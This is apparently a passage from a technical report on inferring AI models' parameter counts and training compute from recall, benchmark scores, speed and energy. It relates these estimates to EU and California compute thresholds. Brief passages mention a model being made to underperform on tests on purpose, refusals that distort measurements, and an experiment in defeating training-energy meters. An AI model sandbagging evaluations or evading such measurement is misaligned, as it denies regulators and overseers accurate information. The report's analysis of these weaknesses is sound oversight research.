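The table compares the two methods. The estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini come from putting their accuracy into Li's formula. For models with two modes, the middle column uses the higher-scoring mode.

| Model | Estimate from obscure facts (90% interval) | Lower bound from famous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
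| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion–2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 390 billion (120 billion–1.2 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 billion (160 billion–1.6 trillion) | 12 billion |

The figures are consistent with one another, since a lower bound is compatible with any larger size. For GPT-4o, they also agree with Erdil's estimate of about 200 billion parameters, which is based on speed and price. But the intervals are so wide that many different estimates would fit them, and a lower bound of 12 billion does little to narrow down the size of a model that might have 500 billion.

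The two methods disagree more clearly about which models are larger. The method based on obscure facts ranks GPT-4.1 as larger than Opus 4.6, whereas Nikolić's curve, before halving, gives 122 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 866 billion for Opus 4.6. At least one method must be affected by something other than total size.

Nikolić notes that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same lower bound and suggests that OpenAI has kept its models under a strict size limit. The open-weight results do not support that inference, because Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, with 1 trillion, also share a lower bound of 111 billion.

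### Refusals and thinking mode

Refusals can make a model look much smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. These scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters on the fitted line. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%. Most of the gap probably comes from refusals, although nobody can confirm that Sonnet 4 still has the facts it declined to give.

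A model should be less likely to refuse to predict the next word of a famous text than to answer Li's questions. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy on Li's questions fell by 7 points, while Nikolić's lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters. A developer could still defeat the next-word test by training a model not to recite texts, for example because of copyright concerns.

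Thinking before answering can help a model retrieve facts stored in its weights, but it cannot add new ones. Across 30 pairs in Li's data, turning thinking on raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, enough to increase the size estimate by about 40%. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Li's line gives an estimate of 181 billion with thinking off and 2.2 trillion with it on. Nikolić tested only models that could answer with reasoning turned off. Access to a search engine would distort either test even more, because the model could look up the answers.

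### Training data and distillation

Both methods assume that developers train on broadly similar text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the data matter by asking models for academic references on 24 topics, some with millions of papers and others with fewer than 50. An automated system checked whether the references were real. Model size and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references across 16 dense models, and 74–94% within a single model family. Recall is therefore probably a better guide to size among models from one developer than across the industry.

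Models of the same size can recall very different amounts, depending on their training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on anonymised text, with most of the facts it could learn about particular people and places removed. It answered 3.9% of the questions on a test of simple facts, compared with 34.7% for the same design trained on ordinary text.

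Commercial developers have no reason to go that far, but they might leave out trivia that a model can look up and use material that improves reasoning instead. Size estimates would then be too low. The flat time trend suggests that this had not happened on a large scale in open-weight models by mid-2026.

Recall can also overestimate size. Li's line puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on recall, even though it is more than twice as large and took more compute to train. V4-Flash trained on more tokens, which may explain part of its lead.

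Even with distillation, a small model cannot store everything a large one has memorised. In one case from Li's data, DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers from the much larger R1. The line gives estimates of 113 billion parameters for the original Llama, 119 billion for the distilled version and 793 billion for R1, so distillation hardly changed the smaller model's apparent size. But R1's answers were mostly worked solutions to reasoning problems. Distillation on text full of obscure facts might raise recall more, up to the smaller model's capacity.

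Li also used wrong answers to look for shared origins. Models trained separately rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong, whereas the median for models from different companies was zero. The figure for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 was below 10%, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model or changed it substantially. Many of these comparisons rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, so they are weak evidence about any single pair. With more questions, the same check could help an outsider judge whether two closed models come from the same pretraining run, and so whether their training compute is likely to be similar.

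## Test scores as a stand-in for training compute

Speed, price and recall are clues mainly to a model's size. Test scores are a more direct clue to its training compute, because more parameters and more training text both tend to raise them. When Epoch AI knows too little about a model's design, data or hardware to estimate its training compute in the usual ways, it may fill in (impute) the figure from the model's scores.

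### Reading a curve backwards

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes the procedure:

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. For a model with unknown compute, find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the model's score.
4. Repeat the fit with some scores left out, to check that the estimates remain reasonable.
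5. Combine the result with any other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

The curve is S-shaped because very weak models all score near zero or the level of random guessing, and very strong ones all score near 100%. Extra compute clearly raises scores only between these extremes.

Epoch AI also recommends fitting the curve to models with similar algorithmic efficiency, meaning their developers got about the same capability from a given amount of compute. For leading models of 2024, it used only models that were roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. This takes judgement, because nobody can calculate a model's efficiency without knowing its compute.

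An invented curve shows how the method works. Suppose that a model trained with 1e25 FLOP scores 50% on some benchmark, and that the ratio of right to wrong answers grows with the square root of compute. Then:

Training compute = 1e25 × (score ÷ (1 − score))²

A model that scores 75% gets three answers right for each one it gets wrong, so the estimate of its training compute is 9e25 FLOP. The last column of the table shows how the estimate changes if the score is two percentage points too high or too low.

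| Score | Imputed compute | Range for an error of two points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0e25 FLOP | 8.5e24 to 1.2e25 |
| 75% | 9.0e25 FLOP | 7.3e25 to 1.1e26 |
| 90% | 8.1e26 FLOP | 5.4e26 to 1.3e27 |
| 95% | 3.6e27 FLOP | 1.8e27 to 1.0e28 |
| 98% | 2.4e28 FLOP | 5.8e27 to no upper limit |

Mistakes in the benchmark make the problem worse. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 96%, so a model that scores 95% is one point below the ceiling rather than five. Correcting for this raises its imputed compute from 3.6e27 to 9.0e28 FLOP, a factor of 25.

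### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A harder benchmark can still separate models that have reached the ceiling of an easier one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that relates them:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML, because WeirdML has a shallower slope.

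Fitting all the values together allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) says one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The published index value is now the average of a model's plausible values, with a 90% interval around it.

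The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that this choice affects the results. It could matter because, under the formula, expected scores of 99% and 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope are 11 index points apart, more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model's other scores limit the effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

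The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the same weakness with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would determine the index value to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within about 4 points.

### How closely scores follow compute

The index is built without assumptions about training compute, so researchers can use it to study how capability relates to compute. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports a similar rise on two individual benchmarks.

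Models vary so much in training compute that an estimate based on test scores can be far off for any one model, even when the overall trend is clear. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and tested on MMLU-Pro. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among models from major developers.

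The researchers then allowed for each model's developer and release period. Among the major developers' models, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency still needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th percentile to reach the same performance. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval for imputed compute extends a factor of about 11 in either direction, close to Epoch AI's "Likely" grade. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the ratio was 186, and the interval extends a factor of about 29, nearly as wide as the "Speculative" grade.

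Developers also differ systematically in how efficiently they use compute. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. A curve fitted to DeepSeek's models would therefore overestimate the compute of a typical Microsoft model by a factor of about 26.

The study also attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. It gets that figure by dividing up the scores of two top models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, released about a year and a half apart. This doesn't show that imputation works well for the leading models, because compute can account for most of a top model's score even if scores are a poor guide to which of two rivals used more compute.

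For example, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and xAI's Grok 4 scores 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, in its original units. By the average slope they used, that gap corresponds to 2.3 times as much training compute for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 actually used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, so someone who inferred GPT-5's compute from its score, using Grok 4 as the reference, would overestimate it by a factor of about 11.

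The slope itself is also uncertain. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that shared the same training recipe but differed in compute. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta:

Compute ratio = e^(difference in capability ÷ k)

The slope k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, so closing it with compute alone would take about 190 times GPT-4's compute at Llama 2's slope and 6,300 times at Llama 3.1's.

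Few compute figures are available to check any of this for recent closed models. Denain's trends leave out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The curve is therefore fitted largely to open-weight models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of these models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, open-weight models score higher for their compute than they otherwise would, and a curve fitted to them would underestimate the compute of closed models.

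### The same score takes less compute each year

Even a well-fitted curve goes out of date, because developers keep finding better training methods and data. If the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold in a year, a curve fitted to last year's models will overestimate the training compute of this year's models by a factor of six.

The proposed densing law describes a similar trend in model size, with capability per parameter doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing nearly 11-fold a year. If it holds, a 7-billion-parameter model could match a 70-billion-parameter model from about a year earlier. Li found that factual recall seems to be an exception.

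Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so the densing law does not give the corresponding fall in compute. If the smaller model were trained on the same number of tokens as the larger one, it would take about a tenth of the compute. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, it would take about a hundredth. If it were trained on ten times as many tokens, the two would take the same compute. Part of the gain in capability per parameter can therefore come from overtraining, as with Llama 3 70B.

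Estimates of algorithmic progress directly measure the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The table gives several from Ho and colleagues and one based on the MMLU-Pro study, which found a 7.5-fold gain between two periods about 20 months apart.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, slope from the Llama families | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
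| Ho and colleagues | Most compute-efficient models, same slope | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, slope from all models | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute needed for a given capability | 10-fold (range 2 to 400) |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5-fold |

The estimates differ partly because some track models that advance the frontier, while others track models that catch up with an earlier result, whose developers can learn from published methods or distil a stronger model. The compute needed to catch up can fall very quickly. In the MMLU-Pro study, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers over the two and a half years studied, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

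An informal analysis of catch-up from 2023 to 2025 estimated the fall at 16-fold or 57-fold a year, depending on how the results were averaged. Critics considered the method unreliable because the results for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. They also argued that newer models may score well partly because developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, or because the models reason for longer. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

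Ho and colleagues provide some evidence on training for benchmarks. They compared models' capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks that they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. By their average slope relating capability to compute, a difference of that size would double a model's imputed compute.

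This disagreement has a large effect on estimates of training compute. A curve based on models two years older than the target gives an estimate 9 times too high if the compute needed for a given score falls threefold a year, and 400 times too high if it falls 20-fold a year. The right correction also depends on whether the target is a frontier model or a cheaper one catching up, which an outsider may not know.

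### Scores also depend on thinking time

A model that reasons at length before answering can score higher without further training. In Yang and Armour's 2026 tests, a higher token limit alone raised four models' AIME scores by 7 to 25 points. For a model that started at 65% on the invented curve, a 7-point gain would nearly double the estimate of its training compute, and a 25-point gain would multiply the estimate by 23.

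The same problem arises when comparing models. OpenAI's o3-mini almost certainly took far less training compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI built o3-mini as a small, cheap model and GPT-4.5 as a very large one. But on Ho and colleagues' scale, o3-mini at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.29 and GPT-4.5 has 2.09, which by the average slope would mean o3-mini took about three times as much. Distillation may account for part of this discrepancy, but long reasoning is probably a major cause.

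By Epoch AI's figures, the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Someone who estimated training compute from a curve fitted to older models would mistake some of the faster rise for extra compute.

Testing every model at the same effort setting would help, but "high" effort can mean very different numbers of tokens in different models. Epoch AI's capability index instead uses each model's best result. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that Epoch AI previously listed each model's configurations separately. One score per model makes capabilities easier to compare, but a best score includes the benefit of whatever inference compute produced it. Testing with reasoning turned off would be better for estimating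 training compute, though some models don't offer that option.

### The circularity problem

Researchers cannot use compute estimated from scores to study how compute affects scores. If a researcher estimates ten models' compute from a curve relating compute to scores and then plots those models on the same graph, all ten will lie exactly on the curve. They will seem to confirm the relation but add no evidence for it.

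The same mistake can hide algorithmic progress. Suppose a new model needed 1e25 FLOP to reach a score that used to take 6e25. Estimating its training compute from the old curve gives 6e25 FLOP, so the new model appears no more efficient than the old ones.

Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude imputed figures from such analyses, and its database records how it estimated each one. The problem is harder to detect in secondhand estimates whose origin is unclear. If a website bases its parameter counts for closed models partly on their test scores, compute estimates calculated from those counts will have the same circularity.

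### Capability and compute need separate answers

Testing a model measures its capability directly, without an estimate of its training compute, but the result depends on the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on the software test SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, but lower on a test that involves identifying places from images. Even the highest index values do not guarantee good results at a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

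A test score indicates only how much training compute a typical model would have needed to reach it. On the invented curve, a score of 75% implies 9e25 FLOP for a model like those used to fit the curve. A developer with better data, a stronger model to distil or longer reasoning at test time could have reached 75% with a small fraction of that compute, and an inefficient developer could have used several times more.

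## Using inference measures for forecasts and legal thresholds

Some legal duties depend on whether a model's training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider, usually the developer, has to notify the European Commission, test the model, limit its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of their turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

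California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations to publish a report on each new model they release and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

### How providers estimate their own compute

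The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 3.0e25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 2.1e25 to 3.9e25. The two methods the Commission describes are essentially Epoch AI's. Providers should make the estimate before the main pretraining run starts. They have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know the model will pass the threshold.

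In the EU, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, even samples they later discard, unless the data are public. They don't count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a teacher model used for distillation. California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. If generating private synthetic data took as much compute as training, a model's EU figure could be twice its Californian one.

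The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 1e23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Two of its own examples show why the compute needed to run a model is a poor guide to whether it meets the threshold. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5e22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeded it at 1.3e23. The second model needs about a sixth as much arithmetic per token, so an outsider judging by speed or energy use would misidentify which model is above the threshold.

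### A worked estimate

Suppose an outsider estimates a closed model's training compute at 3e25 FLOP from its speed, price and recall. All figures in this example are assumed. The number of active parameters could be off by a factor of 2, the number of training tokens by a factor of 5, and the allowance for later training, such as reinforcement learning, by a factor of 2.

If all three errors went in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 20. Independent errors partly cancel, and on a logarithmic scale they combine as follows:

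√((ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)²) = 1.884

e^1.884 = 6.6

The range is therefore 4.6e24 to 2.0e26 FLOP, which includes both legal thresholds. If each factor marks a 90% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the model has about an 83% chance of exceeding the EU's threshold and a 15% chance of exceeding California's. The next table shows how the range would change if the outsider knew one of the inputs exactly.

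| Input known exactly | Remaining error | Range | Thresholds settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6-fold | 4.6e24 to 2.0e26 | Neither |
| Active parameters | 5.8-fold | 5.2e24 to 1.7e26 | Neither |
| Later training | 5.8-fold | 5.2e24 to 1.7e26 | Neither |
| Training tokens | 2.7-fold | 1.1e25 to 8.0e25 | Both |

Only the token count would settle the matter, and it can't be inferred from speed, energy or price. Even a perfect measurement of the model's size would hardly narrow the range.

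The calculation also assumes that the outsider estimates the token count separately from the model's size. If the outsider instead guesses a ratio of tokens to parameters, compute is 6 × ratio × N², so any error in size counts twice. With a fivefold error in the ratio, the combined error rises from 6.6-fold to 9.3-fold.

With a 6.6-fold error in either direction, a central estimate between 1.5e24 and 6.6e25 FLOP can't establish whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, is inside that range.

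### Forecasts

Forecasters can tolerate larger errors because they mainly care about the trend. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.6-fold error in one model's estimate moves it about 14 months along the trend. Over dozens of models, independent errors of that size mostly average out.

Errors that all the estimates share do not average out. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year for three years, or 125-fold in total. A forecaster assumes a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, but developers have been training on more and more tokens, so the newest estimates are three times too low. Measured growth is then only 42-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. If the forecaster extends this trend for another three years while true growth stays at fivefold a year, the projection is nine times too low, because it starts too low and also rises too slowly. This sort of error is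 likely when most of the compute figures are inferred from model size.

Predicting how many models will pass a threshold is harder still, because a small change in the estimates can move many models across the line. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues projected the number of models above 1e25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

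### The case for compute thresholds

Legislators chose training compute despite these difficulties. Another paper, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), compared it with ten alternatives and concluded that it was the best available first filter. A developer can easily calculate it before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Training compute also rises with cost, so a threshold keeps most small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated that 1e25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 1e26 about $70 million. Finally, a developer who uses less compute to get under the threshold generally gets a worse model if its methods stay the same.

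They do not think compute should determine which safety measures a developer has to take. More compute tends to reduce prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. They therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to test the models that the filter selects before deciding what to require. The table gives some of their ratings, which they describe as a first pass. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a model trained with more efficient methods gets a higher figure.

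| Measure | Tracks risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training | Verifiable by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
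| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Energy, speed, price and recall are not on that list. By the same criteria, they would probably rate worse than the parameter count, because they are mostly indirect ways of estimating it and nobody can measure them before the model exists. The high rating for verifying compute assumes that the developer or its cloud provider cooperates, and an outsider without that help faces the 6.6-fold error.

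### What has been argued since

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, for large models, at most about 14%. That reasoning no longer holds for some newer models. Reinforcement learning added about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, and post-training took more compute than pretraining for Cursor's Composer 1.5. The EU and California both count these later stages.

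Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, in which Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They still prefer compute to the alternatives, but for the narrower purpose of picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The researcher Sara Hooker had argued in 2024 that small models increasingly outperform larger ones and that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a smaller model individually if its capabilities or impact justify it, and they agree that the threshold has to move.

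Legal thresholds could also be based on cost or test scores. A cost threshold would need adjusting as chips get cheaper, and it is unclear whether salaries and experiments should count toward the cost. Test scores are available only after training, and a developer could make a model underperform on purpose.

The main disagreement is over which way the threshold should move. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to track the frontier, so they would raise it about four- or fivefold a year. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a limit that would stop anyone from training dangerously capable models. They would adjust it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before, in practice lowering it. Starting from 1e25 FLOP, two years of fivefold annual increases would give 2.5e26 FLOP. Two years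 of sixfold annual cuts, in line with one of Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress, would give 2.8e23 FLOP. These thresholds differ by a factor of 900, so the purpose of the threshold matters far more than the precision of any estimate.

A threshold fixed at 1e25 serves neither purpose well. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. It added that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

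### What inference measures could add

With that many models, a regulator may need a quick way to decide which to look at first. The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before its new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If a provider has not notified the Commission about a model, and the model's speed, price and recall suggest training compute well over 1e25 FLOP, the Commission has good reason to ask about it. A false alarm does little harm because the provider can respond with its parameter and token counts, after which the inference measures are of little further use.

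Inference measures could also serve as a coarse check on a declared compute figure. If a provider declares 8e24 FLOP, an outside estimate with a 6.6-fold error would contradict the declaration only if it exceeded 5.3e25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest spot-checking models declared to be clearly below the threshold by inferring their compute from test scores. On MMLU-Pro the error is about 11-fold, so a model's score would have to imply more than 1.1e26 FLOP to cast serious doubt on a claim that it was below 1e25 FLOP.

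Checking the separate inputs makes more sense. If the provider also states the model's size, a controlled energy test might catch an error in that figure of more than a factor of 2 or 3. It would not catch a wrong token count, which matters more.

Inference measures are probably most reliable for ranking models, at least those from the same developer and generation. Suppose a provider has declared 2e25 FLOP for one model, and a controlled test suggests that a newer one has three times as many active parameters. The newer model took about 6e25 FLOP if it was trained on the same number of tokens, or 1.8e26 if the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same. Both figures are above the EU's threshold, so the provider should have sent a second notification. California's threshold lies between them, so the test could not show whether that state's law applied.

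### Measures that change without retraining

These uses assume that providers have no reason to influence the measurements. If a low reading exempted them from legal duties, they would have a reason to keep it low, and the measure would become less reliable. This pattern is often called Goodhart's law.

Inference measures are especially vulnerable because the operator controls the conditions and can change them at any time. Storing the weights at lower precision, changing the batch size, speeding up the output or cutting the price can each shift an outside estimate, sometimes severalfold, without affecting training compute.

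Providers already do all of these things to save money or attract customers. A regulator who saw a model suddenly become faster and cheaper could not tell whether the provider wanted to avoid the law or just serve more users. A developer who reduces training compute, by contrast, generally has to accept a weaker model. There are exceptions, such as distillation. The EU's count leaves out the training of teacher models, so a distilled model can fall below the threshold despite having abilities that another developer would have needed more compute to reach.

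Recall and test scores are harder to change through hardware settings, but they depend on how often the model refuses to answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 showed. A regulator could fix the test conditions and require access to a version without such refusals. But a regulator with that authority could also ask for the training records.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

A model that its developer uses only internally has no public price or speed, and outsiders cannot query it, but the law may still apply to it. California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and it requires the largest ones to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

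The same problem arises before any model's release. Erben and colleagues think providers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run, up to two weeks before it starts. The run typically takes two to six months, so even if the provider released the model the day training ended, the first outside measurements would come months after the notification was due.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the legal definition of a frontier model. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Inference measures do badly on the first criterion, and outsiders can verify them only for models they can use.

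### Measuring compute while training runs

The direct alternative is to measure training. Energy use during training is a much better guide to training compute than energy use during inference, because it depends on all the arithmetic in the training run, including the part that comes from the number of tokens.

A chip's performance per watt can be used to convert between energy use and training compute. An H100 performs up to 1.4e12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, so 1e25 FLOP would take at least about 2 GWh. At 30–50% utilisation, with the chips near full power, it would take roughly 4 to 7 GWh. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use energy records in this way to check declared compute figures. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, although the Commission's priorities for 2026 set aside further rules on energy reporting.

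One researcher has tested a more precise version on a workstation with two Nvidia V100 chips. The aim was to estimate the FLOP in a training run without seeing the code or data, using only the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them. The basic formula was:

FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher ran each of 88 small training jobs ten times, varying the model shape and batch size between jobs, and calculated the true FLOP from the sizes of the matrices. The researcher fitted the formula's constants on two-thirds of the jobs and tested the formula on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits.

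| Estimator | Median error on ordinary jobs |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

Power alone gave a lower median error than all three signals together, which is encouraging because a power meter is easier to install than equipment that monitors memory or network traffic. The neural network reduced the median error further. However, many individual jobs were off by more than 20% with the three-signal formula.

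The researcher then tried to make the estimates fail. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate for a single job was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7e25 FLOP appear to be 1e25. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on ordinary jobs but also the most vulnerable to manipulation. In some tests the monitoring program also miscounted the number of separate runs.

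Even the worst of these errors is far smaller than the 6.6-fold error from outside. The median error on ordinary jobs is also within the 30% that the Commission allows providers. But the experiment used only two old chips, while frontier training runs use tens of thousands of newer ones. Its jobs all processed random tokens at 16 bits and did not produce a useful model. The same person designed the estimator and the attempts to defeat it, so a separate team might find weaknesses that this person missed.

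A working meter would show how much arithmetic the chips did, but not which model it was for or whether it counts under the law. For the Olmo 3 models, a meter on the whole cluster would have recorded more than five times the GPU-hours of the final runs, because most of the hours went into development. An inspector would need the developer's records to separate development from the final runs. A meter also has to be in place during training, so it cannot measure the compute used to train models that already exist.

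Until such meters work at scale, regulators can compare records from different sources. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing a provider's hardware-based figure with one based on parameters and tokens. The two can differ by up to a factor of 2 even with honest reporting, but a difference of more than a factor of 10 would be evidence of a false report. Both figures come from the provider, so a provider that falsified its records consistently could pass this check. Cloud companies' billing and usage data would be more independent, except where the cloud company and the developer are closely linked. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to get these data.
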